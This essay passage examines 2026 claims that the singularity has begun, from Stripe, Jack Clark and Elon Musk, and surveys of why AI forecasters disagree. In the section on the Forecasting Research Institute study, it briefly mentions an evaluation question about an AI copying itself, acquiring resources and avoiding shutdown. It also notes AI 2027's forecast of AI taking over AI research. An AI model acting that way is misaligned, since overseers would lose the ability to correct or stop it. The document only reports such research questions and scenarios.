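These changes are large, but they describe only Stripe's customers, and Stripe acknowledged in the letter that innovative businesses are more likely to choose it. Atlas now handles more than a quarter of all Delaware incorporations, so part of its growth could come from winning customers from other services. For example, if its share had risen from an eighth to a quarter, its incorporations would have doubled even if the Delaware total had stayed the same.

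Kahn also cites the Nasdaq Economic Institute's analysis of Census data, which doesn't depend on who uses Stripe. One-person firms had risen 20% since 2025, while the formation of larger firms had stayed fairly flat. The institute attributed the rise to AI tools that let one person do the work of several. So how people start businesses probably did change, but much less than Stripe's numbers suggest. Stripe had also been growing quickly before the claimed singularity began, and business payments through it rose 34% in 2025, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

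Stripe had several reasons to like the idea. The letter announced its largest acquisition, OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to different AI models. Axios reported a price of more than $8 billion. Most leading AI start-ups already used Stripe, so it earned more as they grew. The founders also argued that being a private company was a growing advantage in "the vicissitudes of the singularity", which helped them justify staying private to investors who might prefer a stock market listing.

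FT Alphaville's *The silicon god delusion* mocked the letter for stating vague ideas as if they were axioms, while Fintech Brain Food's *Things to know* called the definition "sober" and thought the results supported it. TechSpot's *Stripe says the "singularity" began eight months ago* (2026) concluded that Stripe's singularity is "all about money". That isn't really an objection, because Nordhaus's is too, but Stripe set a much lower threshold. The founders wrote that it was useful to imagine a quadrillion-dollar world economy, roughly ten times the present one. Reaching that size would take about 78 years at 3% annual growth, and a rise in company formation doesn't show that it will happen sooner.

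### Clark's acceleration of science

On 17 October 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, lectured to finance officials at the annual meetings of the IMF and the World Bank in Bangkok. According to Asianet Newsable (2026), he said that the year had brought "convincing evidence that it has now begun", and then, "The singularity is here."

Clark was talking mainly about science. He pointed to AI's progress on hard problems in mathematics, physics and biology, and described a loop in which better AI leads to discoveries that improve technology and infrastructure, which make still better AI possible. He expected every scientist to be able to supervise hundreds or thousands of AI experts. Kahn reports that Clark quoted Vinge as defining the singularity as the moment when AI speeds up science so much that people struggle to keep pace. That definition leaves out the superhuman intelligence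 that Vinge thought essential, and it sounds more like Marc Stiegler's 1989 version.

The mathematical results are good evidence that AI can speed up at least one science. They are weaker evidence for the loop, since most proofs don't help anyone build better AI.

Clark's views had changed quickly. In Conversations with Tyler's *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact (Ep. 242)* (2025), he expected economic growth of only about 3 to 5% a year. In May 2026 he told an Oxford audience that AI might be able to develop its own successors by the end of 2028, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic co-founder says AI-enabled breakthrough worthy of a Nobel Prize possible* (2026). That month he also published a story in *Import AI 458* (2026) about what a positive singularity "might look like". Unless he had also brought the 2028 date forward, his October claim was that science had begun to accelerate,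 not that machines were already building their successors alone.

He also told the officials that American output could reach $44 trillion by 2030. The number comes from one of three scenarios in Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, all at 2025 prices:

| Scenario | What it assumes about AI | US output in 2030 | Gain over an economy without AI | Workers' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
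| Modest | An effect about as large as the internet's | $34.1 trillion | 1.6% | 59.4% |
| Substantial | It can do half of all knowledge work, but firms use it for less | $36.3 trillion | 8.3% | 56.1% |
| Extreme | It outdoes people at most knowledge work, and firms adopt it fast | $44.4 trillion | 32.4% | 45.2% |

In the extreme scenario, growth reaches 15% a year, which would double the economy about every five years. That is still below the 20% threshold Nordhaus set for an economic singularity.

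In the extreme scenario modeled by Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. Anthropic says this scenario would probably need AI that improves itself. The scenario therefore can't serve as evidence that the singularity has begun, because it assumes something very like one. Charles Jones, who helped build the model, found a far slower acceleration in his work with Tonetti, which extrapolated from past automation.

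The model also leaves out demand. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) explains that it calculates what the economy could produce, but not whether anyone could afford to buy it. People who lose their jobs normally spend less, and in the extreme scenario unemployment rises to 12%, according to Yeni Şafak's *AI set to boost US economy while widening income inequality*. Some of the economists who reviewed a draft thought the scenario was better read as a thought experiment. But more than one also thought Anthropic might be underestimating how much AI could speed up technological progress.

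Clark admitted that $44 trillion "sounds very outlandish", according to Report's *AI rapidly improving, could vastly boost US GDP, Anthropic's Clark tells policymakers* (2026). EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026) reported his lecture alongside a Forecasting Research Institute survey in which roughly four fifths of each group thought the world would have changed little by the end of 2030.

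Anthropic benefits when governments believe its product is that powerful. But Clark also asked them for stronger safety testing and oversight, which would cost the company money, so advertising doesn't fully explain the lecture.

### Musk's superintelligence and LeCun's reply

On 22 November 2026, two days after the announcement that Claude had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, Musk again welcomed people to the singularity. This time he said that superintelligence had undeniably arrived, according to El Cronista (2026). He was replying to a joke about the hypothesis and the value of AI companies. He had called the proof a feat of superintelligence the day before, but in the 22 November post he named no model and gave no evidence.

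Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, answered that superintelligence had supposedly arrived, but there were still no cars that could drive themselves anywhere in any conditions, though most 17-year-olds learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. He added that robots can't match what an eight-year-old does without training.

LeCun's example is relevant even if a superintelligence only has to be better at *intellectual* work. Driving and handling objects depend partly on sensors and machinery, but learning is intellectual, and a teenager learns to drive from very little experience. The proof doesn't close this gap, because it shows superhuman ability at one task, reached with an expert choosing the approaches, while "undeniable" superintelligence would have to be far more general. LeCun has an interest too, since he left Meta to start a company that is pursuing a different kind of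 AI.

His reply is especially awkward for Musk, who sells cars and is developing humanoid robots. Musk has also said, according to Yeni Şafak, that growth of 15% a year will come once such robots are in mass production, but nobody is mass-producing them yet.

### Would anyone notice a gradual start?

Altman, Hassabis and Clark were all describing a period that people can live through. Kurzweil had already defined the singularity in 2005 as "a future period" of very rapid change, though he also gave it a date. In 2025 and 2026, executives began to describe the period as one that had already started. The older usage didn't disappear. *Is This the Singularity?*, an October 2026 essay from Telling the Future, is still about whether we are reaching a "point of no return".

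A claim that a period has begun is harder to test than a prediction of an event by a certain date. If someone predicts an event for 2045 and it doesn't happen, the prediction has failed. But a period can begin quietly, and nothing has to happen by a set date for the claim to hold. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that on Altman's view, each new thing AI learns to do could count as another sign that the transformation has arrived. Musk's announcements in January, July and November 2026 show how easily this can happen.

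Defenders answer that a gradual singularity would look ordinary to the people living through it. McKay's *Sam Altman says the Singularity is Here, and it's Disappointingly Boring* describes AI getting smarter than people in many ways while most people's lives stay largely the same. Clark writes in his newsletter, *Import AI 480*, that it is quickly becoming unremarkable for computers to extend human knowledge, just as it did for them to recognize objects in pictures. People get used to things fast, so a lack of astonishment is poor evidence that nothing important is happening.

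This argument can only defend the claim that the singularity has begun, because daily life would also look ordinary if there were no singularity. Arvind Narayanan, who thinks of AI as a normal technology, also expects no sudden break. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), he argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

Altman's dated forecasts are more useful than impressions of how fast things are changing. He expected AI to produce novel insights in 2026, and that autumn's mathematical results largely support this forecast. They also support his view of how quickly AI is improving, although someone could accept all of this without calling it a singularity. His next forecast is for robots that can do real-world tasks in 2027.

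## Why people picture the singularity so differently

If someone can accept Altman's forecasts and still refuse to call the result a singularity, part of the disagreement must be about words. People may also disagree about whether Good's argument works, or start from different assumptions about how fast the world changes. They may compare AI with different things, or believe what suits their jobs. Researchers have run experiments on the effect of wording, surveyed opinion on Good's argument, and compared professions. One small study looked at assumptions about how fast the world changes. Critics' writing about religion and history is mostly interpretation.

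### Tasks and occupations

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. The survey used two definitions of machines that outdo people at everything. Some respondents read about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when unaided machines can do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. Others read about "full automation of labor", which exists when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. Both definitions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", so respondents were meant to ignore whether anyone would use the machines.

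The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task by 2047, but put the same chance for every occupation at 2116, even though machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation, since an occupation consists of tasks. The researchers divided the questions among respondents at random, so the gap is unlikely to be due to one group having more cautious people.

The same gap has appeared in every round of the survey. AI Impacts collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. It analysed 1,580 responses, and about 10% of the people it invited replied, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

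| Year of answers | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

These dates come from averaging all the respondents' forecasts, not from a median respondent, although people often call them medians. Each person gives three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fit a smooth curve to each person's answers, average the curves, and find the year in which the average passes 50%. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement.

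Averaging can also make a small difference of opinion look large. Suppose half the respondents are sure that the machines will arrive by 2035, and the other half are sure that they won't arrive before 2135. The average stays at 50% for a hundred years, and a few people changing their minds could move the date for a 50% chance by a century. Real answers are less extreme, but this may partly explain why the gap is so wide. In 2023 the dates for a 10% chance were 2027 and 2037, only ten years apart.

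Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap. The question about occupations came after questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have reminded respondents of difficulties. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some respondents may also have ignored the instruction to consider whether automation was feasible, not whether it would be deployed. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, suggests that respondents may expect people to keep machines out of at least one job. The feasibility instruction is easy to miss. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of such forecasts, describes full automation as requiring "economic deployment", which the question had ruled out.

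Even the way a question is phrased can change people's forecasts. AI Impacts asked half the respondents how likely a milestone was by certain years, and asked the other half in which year it would reach certain probabilities. The first group put a 50% chance of machines that can do every task 34 years away, while the second group put it 17 years away.

There is good evidence that wording has a large effect, but it can't explain all the disagreement, because people who read the same definition also gave very different dates. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), researchers used "singularity", "takeoff" and "intelligence explosion" in much the same way but still differed widely about when it would happen and how fast.

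People given the same definition can still disagree about whether something already exists. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers about artificial general intelligence, defined as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22% thought it already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 4% thought it impossible. About 26% thought AI that improves itself already existed, and 3% thought it never would. With so few respondents, the larger figures could easily be off by eight or nine points, but opinion was clearly divided. The definitions also left room for interpretation, since the one for self-improving AI required only that human involvement be "reduced".

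Researchers may not realize how much they disagree. Grace and colleagues asked 671 of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when high-level machine intelligence would arrive, and only 10% answered "a lot".

### Whether Good's argument works

People can also agree on what an intelligence explosion would be and disagree about whether it would happen. The 2016 round of the survey, published as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), had 352 respondents, and 232 of them judged a version of Good's argument. In this version, AI systems do nearly all research and development, so improvements in AI speed up technology, including AI itself. In less than five years, technological progress could become more than ten times faster. The researchers asked how likely the argument was to be broadly correct:

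| Answer | Probability it stands for | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Quite likely | 81–100% | 12% |
| Likely | 61–80% | 17% |
| About even | 41–60% | 21% |
| Unlikely | 21–40% | 24% |
| Quite unlikely | 0–20% | 26% |

Half the respondents therefore thought the argument was probably wrong, and fewer than a third thought it was probably right. The median answer was "about even" in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Over the same years, the 50% date for machines that can do every task moved 14 years earlier. The arrival of ChatGPT seems to have changed when researchers expected such machines, but not what they expected to happen next.

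The respondents' other answers suggest they disagree more about speed than about the eventual outcome. The median respondent in 2023 gave a 20% chance of explosive technological progress within two years of high-level machine intelligence and an 80% chance within thirty years. Someone with that view could reasonably reject a sudden singularity and still expect one that takes a generation.

Forecasters also disagree about how fast AI will progress. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study on whether AI could soon make as much progress in two years as it made in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median AI forecasting expert gave this a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster, a person with an unusually good forecasting record, gave it 8%. Estimates rose to 18% in a scenario where AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects.

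The evidence leaves the question open. Estimates of the crucial number in Eth and Davidson's model lie on both sides of the threshold for an intelligence explosion, so two people who have read the same papers could reach opposite conclusions.

### How fast the world usually changes

To find the causes of such disagreements, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people for eight weeks in 2023 and published the results as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). Eleven were specialists who worried that AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably bad. The other eleven, mostly superforecasters, were sceptical. They all read and discussed each other's arguments, then looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. One example was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI could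 copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

At the end, the median estimate of the risk by 2100 was 20% in the concerned group and 0.12% in the sceptical group. Neither group had moved much towards the other. They expected the answer to one of their best questions to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

The two groups started from different assumptions. The sceptics thought that the world usually changes slowly, so they wanted strong evidence before they would expect anything drastic this century. The concerned group thought about what had happened to other animals after humans arrived, such as the large mammals that died out on most continents. The groups' estimates were much closer over longer periods. When the institute asked about a wider range of serious harms from AI over the next thousand years, the sceptics' median estimate was 30% and the concerned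 group's was 40%.

Sharing evidence might not have brought the groups together, even if both had responded to it correctly. If both saw an event that was ten times as likely with a catastrophe coming as without one, the ordinary rules of probability say that someone who started at 0.12% should move to about 1.2%, and someone who started at 20% should move to about 71%. The gap between them would grow from about 20 percentage points to about 70.

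The study is the most direct evidence that deeper assumptions matter, but it had only 22 participants, whom the institute had selected because they disagreed. They were also estimating the risk of catastrophe, which is different from the chance of a singularity, since a person could expect a singularity and think it would go well.

The institute also runs a much larger panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists and other specialists. In the June 2026 results, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was only three years later than the superforecasters', so people can roughly agree on when such machines will arrive without agreeing on what they will do to the world.

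*AI 2027*, by the AI Futures Project, describes a future in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and soon becomes superintelligent. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Narayanan and Kapoor, gives an opposing account. In late 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint essay with some of the *AI 2027* writers to try to work out where they differed. They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists, roughly a machine that can do nearly everything people can. They also agreed that strong AGI would not be normal if companies built and deployed it in the near future, and that governments should watch for a secret intelligence explosion.

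So the two sides partly agree about what strong AGI would do, and much of their dispute is about whether it is close. Evidence therefore has a better chance of bringing them together than the 2023 study might suggest. But they haven't agreed on a date yet. The AI Futures Project's November 2026 update, cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), has a title ending "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

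### Chips, factories, evolution and the end of the world

How fast a person expects the world to change may depend on which past change they have in mind. Kurzweil thinks of computer chips, Hanson of the Industrial Revolution, Vinge of the difference between people and animals, and Narayanan and Kapoor of the slow spread of electricity.

These comparisons go with very different forecasts, but it is hard to show that they cause them. Someone who already expects slow change might choose the comparison to electricity because it fits. Researchers could test this by asking people to think about one comparison or another before giving a date, as AI Impacts did with tasks and occupations. Without such a test, the idea that comparisons shape forecasts remains a plausible guess, with some support from what the 22 forecasters said about their reasoning.

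In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini, political scientists at Georgetown University, trace how one comparison became a belief that radical change must come. Henry Adams derived a law of history from the growth of coal output. In 1983 Vinge claimed that people could be surer of the singularity than of the process that would lead to it. Ten years later, he added that competition would drive everyone to try to build superhuman machines before their rivals did. Kurzweil then extended the curve of computer progress back to the beginning of the universe and called the singularity our "destiny". In *The Coming Wave* (2023), Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, described technology itself as the force that nobody can stop.

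Fisher and Severini think this history also affects more cautious writers. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom rejected arguments based on Kurzweil's curves and relied on surveys of experts instead. But the experts may have got their expectations from the same tradition, in which case the survey results would only be the old idea expressed in numbers. Believing the change is inevitable can also help bring it about, if companies and governments race to avoid coming second.

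Sceptics also extrapolate from the curves they favour. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to American internet use and expected it to level off at around 72% of the population, but by early 2025 it was about 92% and still rising. The economist Daron Acemoglu avoids long extrapolations by limiting his forecast of AI's effects to ten years. He and Kurzweil may seem to disagree more than they do, because much of what Kurzweil predicts falls outside that period.

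According to Fisher and Severini, people disagree mainly about whether a non-biological mind is possible, how far ahead anyone can sensibly forecast, and whether innovation will outrun the obstacles to it. They say none of the available answers can be proved scientifically. That claim seems too strong for the third question, since researchers can measure whether AI research is speeding up. The history they present is good evidence that writers passed the idea of inevitability from one to another, but it doesn't show how many people believe in a singularity for that reason.

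Other critics compare belief in the singularity to religion, as Ken MacLeod did when he joked about "the rapture for nerds". In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), the scholar of religion Robert Geraci argues that some popular books on robotics and AI have the same structure as Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. In both, people feel trapped in a flawed world, expect a perfect one to replace it, and hope to enter it in new bodies. Kurzweil's hope that people will merge with machines fits this well. So does his answer of "Not yet", quoted by Fisher and Severini, when the makers of a documentary asked him whether God exists.

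The philosopher John Gray wrote in 2011 that science now gives people the kind of hope that magic once did, including the hope of escaping death, and cited Kurzweil as an example. Three other critics called belief in the singularity "fideistic", meaning based on faith instead of evidence.

The resemblance is real for some writers but much weaker for others. Nordhaus, for example, defines the singularity as economic growth above 20% a year, and his definition involves no hope of gaining a new body. Eden also notes that critics often attack the plots of films such as *The Terminator*, in which machines rise up against people, although most careful writers on the subject reject that story.

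Even a close resemblance to religion can't show that belief in the singularity is false. In 1931 Georges Lemaître, a physicist and Catholic priest, proposed that the universe began as a single "primeval atom". Some physicists distrusted the theory because it sounded like the biblical creation. Astronomers eventually accepted that the universe had a hot, dense beginning because they measured the radiation left over from it, and Lemaître's religion didn't affect those measurements. Similarly, a person's wish to live forever has no bearing on whether machines can design better machines.

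Forecasters' motives are still a reason to check their predictions for bias, and sometimes we can. Kevin Kelly suggested that people tend to predict a singularity just in time to save themselves from death. If so, older forecasters should give nearer dates than younger ones. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala (2012) tested this on 95 predictions of when AI would arrive and found no such pattern. Many forecasters of all ages predicted it would arrive in 15 to 25 years.

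### Profession and interest

Opinions differ between professions. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018 and found that every forecast differed significantly by conference. Attendees of a conference on human-level AI expected it sooner and were more certain.

Surveys that draw heavily on people who work on artificial general intelligence may favor earlier dates, because people seldom devote their careers to something they expect to be centuries away. Of the 170 people who answered the main survey Bostrom relied on, 72 had attended a conference on the subject, according to *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017). But *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey in which machine learning researchers in general also gave a 50% chance of general AI by 2060. Enthusiasts were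 therefore not the only ones who expected it around the middle of the century.

People who work more closely on AI seem to expect more progress. Portfolio reports that the public expected less progress than the Forecasting Research Institute's experts on 71% of the questions, and that the median expert expected much less than the heads of the leading AI companies did.

Self-interest could produce this pattern, since company heads who announce the singularity also sell AI. Better information could also produce it, because those companies see their systems months before anyone else. People who expect rapid progress may also be more likely to join an AI company. The surveys show that profession and opinion are correlated, but they can't separate these causes. They also probably include too few people from the leading companies, whose researchers now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts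 samples from.

One way to look for the effect of pay is to see what people say after they stop receiving it. In 2026 the non-profit Palisade Research released interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI, still expected superintelligence to have almost godlike power, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. His view is evidence that salary isn't the only cause of such expectations. However, Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts, and people with strong views were more likely to agree to an interview. Former employees can also have new interests, such as a book to sell or an organization to fund. When the interviewers raised marketing, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because an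 AI company paid her.

Critics on both sides accuse their opponents of bad motives. The investor Marc Andreessen has described some of those who warn about AI as company heads who want regulation to protect them from competitors. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who left Google and warns about AI, has attributed the difference between optimists and pessimists to temperament, and said that he was "mildly depressed". Neither has offered data for these explanations. Accusations of self-interest are easy to make because almost everyone who knows the subject well earns a living from it.

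Knowing the subject well doesn't make someone good at forecasting it either. In 2023, the researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues expected it would be 27 years before AI could solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as those on the Millennium Prize list. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof less than three years later.
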